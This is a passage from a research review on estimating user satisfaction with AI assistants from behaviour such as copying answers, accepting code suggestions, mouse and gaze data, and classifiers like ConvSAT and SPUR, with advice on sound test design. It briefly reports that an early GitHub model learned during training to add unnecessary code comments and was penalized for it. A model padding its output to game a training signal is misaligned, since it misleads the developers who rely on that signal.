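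They tested the method on three public datasets of rated answers and simulated the copies. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each method's predictions account for.

| Dataset | Treating uncopied answers as bad | Best competing method | Wang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

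The best competing method on each dataset achieved most of the improvement, and the new method added another 0.03 to 0.05. Some other corrections helped much less, and on HelpSteer a few did worse than treating uncopied answers as bad. The correction matters most when copies are rare. On UltraFeedback, the gap between the first and last columns was about 0.65 when simulated users copied 10% of the answers they liked, and about 0.10 when they copied 90%.

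These results are weak evidence about real users. By the paper's description, a simulated user's chance of acting depended only on whether the answer had a good label, so the test doesn't seem to include the difference between factual questions and casual chat that motivates the method. GPT-4, rather than users, assigned the labels in UltraFeedback. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a "liked" answer is a harmless one, but a real user who asks for harmful instructions would be more likely to copy the answer that provides them.

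### Copying and time saved

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) recorded real copying to test whether the assistants that people copy from most also save them the most time. The 243 programmers, 80% of them computer-science students, spent 35 minutes on short Python tasks. One group worked without AI, another could question a language model in a chat window, and a third had autocomplete, which suggests code in gray that the programmer can accept with the tab key. The models were far weaker than today's, so the study is now mainly useful for how the measures relate to one another.

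| Model | Chat answers copied | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Average helpfulness rating (1–10) | Time per task compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 29% | 9% | 4.2 | 10 seconds longer |
| CodeLlama-34b | 27% | 5% | 3.3 | 64 seconds shorter |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 15% | 5.1 | 78 seconds shorter |

The task times combine the chat and autocomplete groups, and participants without AI averaged 400 seconds per task. Within the chat groups, people with CodeLlama-34b finished tasks 22.8% faster than those with the smaller CodeLlama-7b (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%), but they copied from a slightly smaller share of answers (27% compared with 29%).

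The two-point difference in copy rates is not statistically significant. The chat participants received 1,055 answers from four models (the fourth was GPT-4o). If each model gave about a quarter of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from 10 points more copying with CodeLlama-7b to 6 points more with CodeLlama-34b. The interval should be somewhat wider because each participant received several answers. The study therefore doesn't establish that copying is unrelated to time saved, but anyone comparing these two models by copy rate alone could not have told that one was much faster to work with.

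The evidence on autocomplete is stronger. Participants accepted three times as many suggestions from GPT-3.5 as from CodeLlama-34b (p < 0.001), although the two models saved similar amounts of time.

Ranking the three models by copying or by acceptance gave the same order as the participants' helpfulness ratings. With only three models, two rankings will agree by chance one time in six, but the participants' comments make the pattern plausible. In chat, CodeLlama-34b took about 10 seconds to answer, twice as long as the other two models, and several people complained about the wait. In autocomplete, people complained that CodeLlama-34b's suggestions ignored the code they had already written or were in the wrong programming language. The extra delay in chat had no significant effect on performance, so it may have annoyed people without slowing them down much.

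Acceptance can also mislead because programmers sometimes accept a suggestion just to see it with syntax highlighting, then delete it. Copying partly shares this problem. To account for it, Mozannar and colleagues checked whether accepted code was still there after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b remained more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, a pattern that matches the time savings better than the acceptance rates do.

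### Acceptance and perceived productivity

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study, found almost the opposite. The researchers surveyed users of GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, and matched 2,047 responses with four weeks of each person's usage data. Users rated their agreement with 12 statements, such as that they finished tasks faster with Copilot, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a score for perceived productivity.

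The acceptance rate predicted this score better than any other usage measure, but its correlation of 0.24 is weak and accounts for about 6% of the variation in the scores. The share of suggestions that users accepted and left unchanged for ten minutes had a correlation of 0.17. Among accepted suggestions, the share that remained unchanged for ten minutes had no correlation with the score. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that code can be useful as a template even if the programmer rewrites most of it.

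The two studies can both be right because they use different criteria. Ziegler and colleagues compared acceptance with users' self-reported productivity, while Mozannar and colleagues compared it with measured time. Mozannar and colleagues also asked users to rate helpfulness, and acceptance correlated with those ratings.

They also made different comparisons, as Mozannar and colleagues compared several models, while Ziegler and colleagues compared users of a single tool. People who are enthusiastic about Copilot may accept more suggestions and also be more likely to say it helps them, regardless of how good the suggestions are. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) gives this explanation some support. Accepted suggestions came disproportionately from developers who had accepted a larger share of earlier ones, so acceptance partly reflects habit. *A survey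 of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) found a substantial relationship between scientists' perceived productivity and the number of lines of code they typically accept at once, but the scientists reported both in the same questionnaire.

Perceived productivity can differ greatly from measured productivity. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), from the research organization METR, experienced programmers estimated that AI had reduced their working time by 20%, but it had slowed them down by about that much. The slowdown result is out of date. METR (2026) reports that its newer experiment probably understates the benefit of AI, because many developers declined to take part rather than work without it. The mistaken estimates are still a reason not to treat users' own reports as a measure of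 time saved.

Satisfaction also differs from time saved. In a survey of 2,898 engineers, *Beyond the Commit* (2026) found that 86% were satisfied with Copilot, although about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. Nearly 400 were very satisfied although they saved only 30 minutes, and more than 100 saved over two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied. A company that wants to know whether users are satisfied should therefore test acceptance against satisfaction, rather than reject acceptance as a signal just because it doesn't track time saved.

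Acceptance rates can also vary slightly with when people work. Copilot users in the United States accepted 21.2% of suggestions during weekday working hours and 23.5% at weekends. Much of this difference seems to depend on who is working, since people who normally coded only on weekdays accepted fewer suggestions than usual when they coded at a weekend. A company comparing two versions of a tool should therefore run them at the same time and assign users at random.

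A company can also raise the acceptance rate without improving the tool. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of cutting every suggestion in half. Suppose Copilot shows 100 suggestions and users accept 27 of them. If it showed the first half of each suggestion on its own, users would accept 27 of those, then see and accept the 27 matching second halves. The acceptance rate would rise from 27% to 54 out of 127, or 43%, even though users accepted the same code.

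According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that users accept and keep. Longer suggestions aren't necessarily better, though. During training, an early version of a newer model learned to add unnecessary comments to its code, so GitHub penalized them.

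### Mouse movements and gaze

How users read an answer may show whether it interests them, even if they neither copy nor accept anything. In the research on abandoned searches, reading time on phones was only weakly related to satisfaction, but reading had to be inferred from what was on the screen.

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, measured reading more directly. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to choose a Wikipedia topic and ask language models at least three questions about it. About ten times a second, the study's website recorded the mouse's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking on the screen. After removing unreliable workers, the researchers had data from 59 people.

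In 695 comparisons, workers saw answers from two models side by side and stated which they preferred. Programs that used only the text of the question and answers predicted the preference in about 55% of cases, little better than guessing. A program that also used mouse and gaze data was right in 64% of cases. If workers preferred the left and right answers about equally often, these accuracies correspond to kappas of roughly 0.1 and 0.28.

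Workers tended to spend more time on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. The mouse data contributed more than the gaze data, as accuracy was 63% without gaze and 61% without the mouse. The mouse was most useful for long answers, because workers had to move it into the text box to scroll. With short answers, the mouse could rest anywhere while they read, so the program relied more on gaze.

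The 64% accuracy is probably too high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful measures using all the data, including the cases they later tested the program on. Accuracy was 61% when the program used every measure, which avoids this problem. Some of the measures also cover the time when workers were answering the rating questions, which appeared below the two answers, so the mouse data may reflect the rating itself as well as the reading before it.

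Side-by-side answers also make the task easier than in an ordinary chat. The program can compare how long the same worker spends on each answer, which removes the difference between fast and slow readers. When workers saw a single answer and scored it from 1 to 5, the program accounted for only about 5% of the variation in scores. This was partly because workers rarely changed their scores within a session and some scored more generously than others, but a chat company would face the same differences between users.

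Unlike ordinary users, the workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and judge every answer before asking the next question, so they had a reason to read answers they would otherwise have skipped. Just 27 people completed 80% of the tasks. An ordinary user who needs a train time will read quickly and leave, while one who rereads a paragraph about tax may be confused by it. The relationship between reading time and preference could easily be weaker for such users, or even reversed.

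Chang and colleagues also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, then had GPT-4.1-mini score the new answers from 1 to 10. Predictions from text and mouse data improved the average score by 0.35 points, compared with 0.12 for text alone. Adding gaze data made the predictions more accurate but reduced the gain to 0.19, and training on the workers' actual stated preferences gave only 0.11. This suggests that the gain from training is a poor measure of a signal's validity, because predictions that were wrong more than a third of the time worked better in training than the preferences they were meant to predict. The researchers' explanation is that each prediction came with a degree of confidence, so the training could give more weight to clear cases. The workers' stated preferences recorded only which answer was better.

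## Combining signals to estimate satisfaction

Single signals are weak, so researchers combine several into one estimate. This works best when the signals carry separate information. The invented signal used earlier raises the probability that a user disliked an answer from 14% to 45%. Adding a second, equally strong signal raises it to 80% if the two occur independently of each other among both satisfied and dissatisfied users. But a curt tone and a repeated request will often come from the same short message, and then the second signal adds little to the first.

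Researchers estimate satisfaction by collecting conversations, obtaining a satisfaction label for each, and fitting a model that predicts the labels from signals in the logs. They use the fitted model to work out how much each signal adds to the prediction, and they test it on new conversations. The accuracy they report depends heavily on who supplied the labels, how common each label was, and how they chose the test conversations.

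### Task success minus costs

An early method was meant for telephone services such as train timetables. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed the formula

performance = α × N(κ) − (w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …)

Here κ measures task success as the kappa agreement between the information that callers and the system exchanged and the correct information for the task. The terms c₁, c₂ and so on measure things a good system keeps low, such as the number of utterances or the number used to repair misunderstandings. N converts each quantity into standard deviations above or below its average, which puts seconds and utterances on the same scale. The weights α, w₁ and w₂ come from a regression predicting callers' answers to a satisfaction survey.

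Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with 16 invented callers to two train services. One service checked each detail with a yes/no question, and the other built its checks into the next question. The regression gave a weight of 0.40 to task success and 0.78 to repairs. The number of utterances dropped out of the regression because it correlated at 0.91 with the number of repairs.

Two of the invented callers completed the task perfectly. The formula estimates that the one with 30 repair utterances was 0.44 standard deviations below average satisfaction, and the one with almost none was 1.43 above it. The formula explained 92% of the variation in satisfaction, but the data were made up, so this is not evidence about real callers.

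The formula is hard to use for chat mainly because it requires a measure of success. In a timetable experiment, the researchers assign the journey, so they know the correct answer. When someone asks a chat assistant how to deal with a difficult boss, there is no predetermined correct answer to check the response against.

Walker and colleagues point out that a company can stop collecting ratings once it knows how much weight to give each signal. They also warn against applying those weights to other systems or tasks, which limits how long a company can safely go without ratings.

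### Clicks, speech and touch

*Predicting User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to a voice assistant on a phone. Sixty students each did nine tasks (one for practice), such as picking a restaurant and getting directions to it. They rated their satisfaction out of 5 after each task. The researchers counted a 4 or 5 as satisfied, and 64% of the 540 tasks received one of those ratings. They split the data into ten parts and tested the prediction program on each part after training it on the other nine.

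| Signals | Accuracy | Dissatisfied tasks found | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and number of requests | 70.6% | 30% | 0.27 |
| The same, plus similar-sounding requests | 78.5% | 66% | 0.52 |
| The same, plus touch and reading | 78.8% | 63% | 0.52 |
| The same, plus behavior on web results pages | 80.8% | 73% | 0.58 |

(The kappas follow from the published recall figures.)

The program that used only clicks and requests was less than seven points better than always guessing "satisfied", and it missed most of the unhappy users. The largest improvement came from comparing how consecutive requests sounded. If the assistant transcribes "WhatsApp" as "what's up" and the user tries again, the program can recognize the repeated request because the two transcripts sound the same, even though they are spelled differently.

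Kiseleva and colleagues emphasize touch and reading signals, but these added only 0.3 points at first. The program gained another two points when it also used pages of ordinary web results, which earlier versions had not used. The researchers didn't test those pages without the touch signals. The two-point gain may therefore come partly from detecting that the assistant had fallen back on a web search, which users disliked.

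Some signals meant something different from what they mean in web search. A searcher who returns from a page within 15 seconds is usually disappointed, but in this study the number of such visits correlated with satisfaction at 0.31, compared with 0.12 for visits of more than 30 seconds. The share of the screen that an answer filled correlated with satisfaction at 0.35 for structured answers, such as a list of hotels, and at −0.35 for web results.

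The number of requests had the strongest correlation with satisfaction, at −0.49. Part of this may be due to the tasks, since the students needed about two requests to check the weather but seven or eight to plan a vacation. The same nine tasks appeared in the training and test data, so the program could have learned to recognize hard tasks without learning much about how well the assistant handled them.

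### Ratings of a social chatbot

*Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (Choi, Ahmadvand and Agichtein, 2019) describes ConvSAT, a program that predicts whether a user is satisfied with a conversation. The data were 5,044 conversations between Alexa customers and the team's entry in the 2018 Alexa Prize, each rated by the customer. ConvSAT combines the text of a conversation with about 50 other measures, including pauses, sentiment, repeated words and changes of topic. It correctly classified the user as satisfied or dissatisfied in 73.1% of the test conversations.

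However, only 93 of the 5,044 conversations were in the test set. ConvSAT got 68 of them right and the best competing program got 66, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for ConvSAT's accuracy runs from about 63% to 81%.

It is also unclear which users counted as satisfied. The stated rule, a rating above 3.5, gives 55 satisfied users out of 93, or 59%. But the published precision, recall and accuracy exactly fit 36 satisfied and 57 dissatisfied users, as if only five-star ratings had counted as satisfied. With either split, always guessing the more common label would be right about 60% of the time.

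To choose the cutoff, Choi and colleagues had someone read comments from 20 users at each star rating. The reader judged 80% of the three-star users dissatisfied, along with 40% of the four-star and 15% of the five-star users. If these comments were typical, about a quarter of the users who gave four or five stars were not really satisfied. The true share is probably lower, because fewer than 1% of raters left a comment and people with a complaint are more likely to do so.

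Choi and colleagues also tested ConvSAT on 1,866 single answers from the same 93 conversations, and it was right 79.3% of the time. They suggest that whole conversations are harder because the program has to take in everything from beginning to end. But the labels also came from different people, since users rated the conversations and two people reading transcripts labeled the answers.

The answers in the training data had no labels, so the researchers used rules to label them. Four consecutive exchanges on one topic or four consecutive agreements counted as satisfaction, and four consecutive refusals counted as dissatisfaction. The program filled in the remaining labels from a running average and used the user's own rating for the last answer. These rules were right 73.5% of the time when applied directly to the test answers.

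The most useful behavioral measure was the user's longest pause before speaking. Other useful measures included sentiment, the speech recognizer's lowest confidence, the number of words, swearing, how deeply the conversation went into one topic, and whether it had touched on the World Cup or emotional support. This ranking comes from individual answers, so it doesn't show what predicts users' ratings. Topic depth was bound to do well because one of the labeling rules used it. The longest pause so far never decreases during a conversation, so it may partly indicate how late in the conversation an answer came.

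Removing the behavioral measures lowered ConvSAT's accuracy on single answers by only about two points, so most of its predictive information evidently came from the text.

### Deciding to go on or stop

For their Chinese search conversations, Chu and colleagues tried to predict satisfaction with the whole conversation from labels for its single answers and from the user's decision, after each one, to go on or stop. Their model assumes that users continue only if they still have patience and don't yet have what they need:

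chance of continuing = p × (1 − s)

Here p is the chance that the user still has patience, and s is the chance that the user is already satisfied. Both depend on the answers so far, including their length, and s also depends on how satisfying they were. An answer's effect on satisfaction fades as the conversation goes on, but its effect on patience doesn't. The program searches for the values that best fit when users continued and stopped. It then combines the user's final patience with the satisfaction estimates from throughout the conversation into one score.

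This step requires no ratings of whole conversations, so it would suit a company that has few of them. But behavior alone can't separate the two causes of stopping. The chance of continuing is 0.54 both for a user with p = 0.9 and s = 0.4 and for one with p = 0.6 and s = 0.1, although the first is much more likely to leave satisfied. The program has to tell these users apart by the answers they received.

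The researchers used the paired test described earlier, in which the program picks which of two conversations by the same user was satisfying. With outside raters' labels for the answers, it was right for 70.1% of pairs, compared with 64.6% for the median of the labels. Much of this gain didn't depend on modeling patience, since a weighted average of the labels, adjusted for short answers and conversation length, reached 69.6%.

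With the users' own labels for each answer, the model reached 86.9%, barely above the 86.3% for the median of those labels. Chu and colleagues attribute the small difference to the order in which users gave their ratings, which had already inflated the median's score.

The adjustment for length worked because satisfying conversations were slightly longer, averaging 3.15 answers compared with 2.62. For the phone assistant, more requests were associated with less satisfaction. A company would therefore make its estimates worse if it used an adjustment from a study where length had the opposite relationship to satisfaction from the one in its own product.

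### Language models with a scoring guide

A language model can read a conversation and estimate satisfaction without any list of signals prepared in advance. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write its own scoring guide first. Their method, SPUR, has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads conversations that users have marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and lists up to three ways in which each user showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
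2. It condenses these lists, one batch at a time, into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction.
3. For a new conversation, it decides whether each sign is present and scores its importance from 1 to 10. The estimate is the total for satisfaction minus the total for dissatisfaction.

For Microsoft's Bing Copilot, the signs of satisfaction included thanks, follow-up questions and sharing personal details. The signs of dissatisfaction included repetition, errors, a change of topic and a sudden end to the conversation. All 20 signs were significantly related to the thumbs ratings, though in a dataset of 50,000 conversations even a weak relationship can be statistically significant.

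With 400 conversations for training and 40,000 for testing, SPUR reached a weighted F1 of 75.4% (the average of the two labels' F1 scores, weighted by how common each label is). GPT-4 without the guide reached 68.3%. A simple regression on a numerical summary of the text, which is much cheaper, reached 73.3%, only 2.1 percentage points below SPUR.

SPUR's weighted recall, which is the same as accuracy, was 77.2%. Lin and colleagues don't report the share of conversations with a thumbs-up, but about 70% of conversations may have had the same label. Two weaker methods had an accuracy of about 70% and an F1 of about 58%, which is what a program would get in that case by giving every conversation the more common label. If the split was 70/30, SPUR was about seven points more accurate than such a program and probably missed around half of the conversations with the less common label, presumably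 the thumbs-down.

A reward model had an accuracy of only 52%. Lin and colleagues point out that such models learn from people outside the conversation rather than from the user. A general quality score may therefore be a poor stand-in for satisfaction.

The guide also had to change with the product. Relearning the Copilot guide on each of three other collections, two of task-oriented conversations and one of movie recommendations, raised F1 by 9% to 21% over using the original. The largest gain was for a booking service, where 14 of the 20 signs were new. For example, its users showed satisfaction by accepting a booking, which has no equivalent in a conversation about history.

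Because GPT-4 was too expensive to run on billions of conversations, the team trained small programs to imitate its decisions about thanks and negative feedback. In a week of Copilot traffic, users expressed more of their approval through thumbs ratings and more of their dissatisfaction in words, so an estimate based on only one of these channels would be skewed.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the guide to find satisfied and dissatisfied messages in WildChat. No user ratings were available, so four experts labeled more than 500 messages from 50 conversations and settled disagreements by discussion. GPT-4's labels for satisfaction matched the experts' in 91.7% of cases, with 73.2% precision and 73.6% recall.

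These three figures imply that only about 16% of the messages expressed satisfaction, so a program that never detected satisfaction would have been right about 84% of the time. About 30% of the messages expressed dissatisfaction. GPT-4 detected it with 81.8% accuracy and 83.3% precision, but its recall was 48.4%, so it missed more than half of the messages in which the experts saw dissatisfaction.

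The 50 conversations also seem unlike the rest of WildChat. GPT-4 flagged about 16% of their messages as satisfied, but no more than 3% of users' messages in the full collection, so its precision on the full collection could be quite different. Even among conversations with more than one turn, at most 13% contained a signal of either kind.

Half of the instances of dissatisfaction the experts found were requests to revise an answer or repeated versions of a question. The studies of follow-up messages showed that satisfied users write such messages too. The experts and GPT-4 applied the same definitions, so their agreement can't show whether the definitions were right.

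More recent tests on users' own judgments, such as those of OpenAI's classifier and of the methods in Saito and colleagues' study, suggest similar limits. In Hong and colleagues' half-and-half test, Claude Opus 4.7's recognition rates correspond to a kappa of about 0.5.

### Why the accuracies are hard to compare

The table compares the main results. The kappas are calculated from the published figures, and the base rate for Lin and colleagues is the estimate explained above.

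| Study | Source of the labels | Test cases | Always guessing the commoner label | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiseleva and colleagues | Users | 540 tasks in ten parts, apparently not split by user | 64% | 80.8% | 0.58 |
| Choi and colleagues, conversations | Users | 93 conversations | about 60% | 73.1% | 0.47 |
| Choi and colleagues, answers | Transcript readers | 1,866 answers from the same conversations | 57% | 79.3% | 0.57 |
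| Chu and colleagues | Users, with raters' labels as input | Ten samples of 767 pairs | 50% | 70.1% | 0.40 |
| Lin and colleagues | Users' thumbs | 40,000 conversations, average of five splits | about 70% | 77.2% | about 0.4 |
| Shi and colleagues, satisfaction | Experts reading transcripts | Over 500 messages | 84% | 91.7% | 0.69 |
| Shi and colleagues, dissatisfaction | Experts reading transcripts | The same messages | 70% | 81.8% | 0.50 |

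The highest accuracy and the highest kappa were both measured against labels from people who read the transcripts. This is a recurring problem, because transcript readers and programs rely on the same cues. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users are dissatisfied, and 120 of them complain, along with 35 of the satisfied users. A rater who goes by complaints will mark these 155 users as dissatisfied. A program that detects complaints will agree with the rater every time but find only 40% of the dissatisfied users.

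Test sets with many dissatisfied users make programs look more useful than they would be in an ordinary product. Kiseleva and colleagues' best program flagged 73% of the tasks that dissatisfied users and wrongly flagged 15% of the tasks that satisfied them. Because 36% of the tasks in the test set dissatisfied users, about 73% of the flags were correct. At the same error rates, 45% of the flags would be correct in a product where 14% of tasks dissatisfied users, and 21% where 5% did. Tests that pair a good conversation with a bad one make programs look even more useful, because the program only has to pick which of the two is bad.

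Another fault is having the same users in the training and test data. With 540 tasks assigned at random to ten parts, the training data would include other tasks by the same student for almost every test task. If half the students are satisfied with 90% of their tasks and the other half with 38%, a program that recognizes students by how they swipe and predicts each one's usual rating will be right 76% of the time. It will have learned nothing about the assistant, and with new students it will do no better than always predicting "satisfied", which is right 64% of the time.

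The same can happen with messages from one conversation, as in Saito and colleagues' data. It was probably a minor issue for ConvSAT's conversation ratings, since about 95% of the conversations came from different users.

Programs also lose accuracy when a company moves them to a new product. The relearned scoring guides are direct evidence of this, and the short visits on the phone assistant show how it can happen even when the program isn't at fault. Redesigning the same product can have a similar effect.

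### Designing a sound test

To check its estimates, a company needs ratings from a random sample of users, including those who showed no signal. It should also follow up with some of the people who don't reply, as with users who leave silently. Kiseleva and colleagues recommend asking people for ratings while they do their own tasks, which avoids the artificial goals of a laboratory study.

All of a user's conversations should go in either the training data or the test data. Ideally, the test conversations should also come from later weeks than the training conversations, because the company will use the program on future conversations. If it plans to use the program in a second product, it needs to test it there too. The researchers should choose the signals and the threshold for a flag before they look at any test ratings, because otherwise they will tend to choose ones that happen to suit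 the test conversations.

For such a test to measure recall to within five percentage points, the company needs ratings from nearly 400 dissatisfied users. If 14% of users are dissatisfied, it has to collect about 2,700 ratings.

A company can find dissatisfied users faster by oversampling the conversations that the program has flagged, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose the program flags 15,600 of 100,000 conversations, and the company collects 500 ratings from the flagged group and 500 from the rest. It finds 225 dissatisfied users in the first group (45%) and 40 in the second (8%). Calculated from these counts alone, recall would be 225 out of 265, or 85%. But applying the percentages to the full groups gives 7,020 dissatisfied users with a flag and 6,752 without one, so recall is only 51%.

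Most of the uncertainty in this estimate comes from the unflagged group. The true share of dissatisfied users in that group could be from 5.6% to 10.4%, which would put the recall between 44% and 60%. The company should therefore collect more of its ratings from unflagged users, even though most of those users will be satisfied.

The results should include the base rate, precision and recall, with confidence intervals that account for some users having several conversations. They should also compare the program with simple alternatives, such as always guessing the more common label, using only the conversation's length, or using only the assistant's answers. If the program does no better than one that uses only the answers, as in Saito and colleagues' study, it has probably learned little from users' behavior. If the company also cares about correctness, it needs experts to judge some of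 the answers, and it should report the comparison with their judgments separately.

A company that only wants to track average satisfaction has to check that the program's errors don't change between versions, which it can do by continuing to survey a small random sample. Suppose the program estimates that 15% of all users of a new version are dissatisfied. Among the surveyed users, it estimates 15.5%, but 18% say they are dissatisfied. The program's estimate is 2.5 points too low for these users, so adding 2.5 points to the 15% gives a better estimate for all users, 17.5%.

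This correction works even if the program is poor, as long as the survey is random and people answer it. A better program reduces the number of ratings the company needs. With the best possible weighting, estimates that correlate with the ratings at r reduce that number by a share of r². At a correlation of 0.5, roughly the level that most of these studies reached with users' own labels, 750 ratings combined with the program are about as informative as 1,000 ratings alone.
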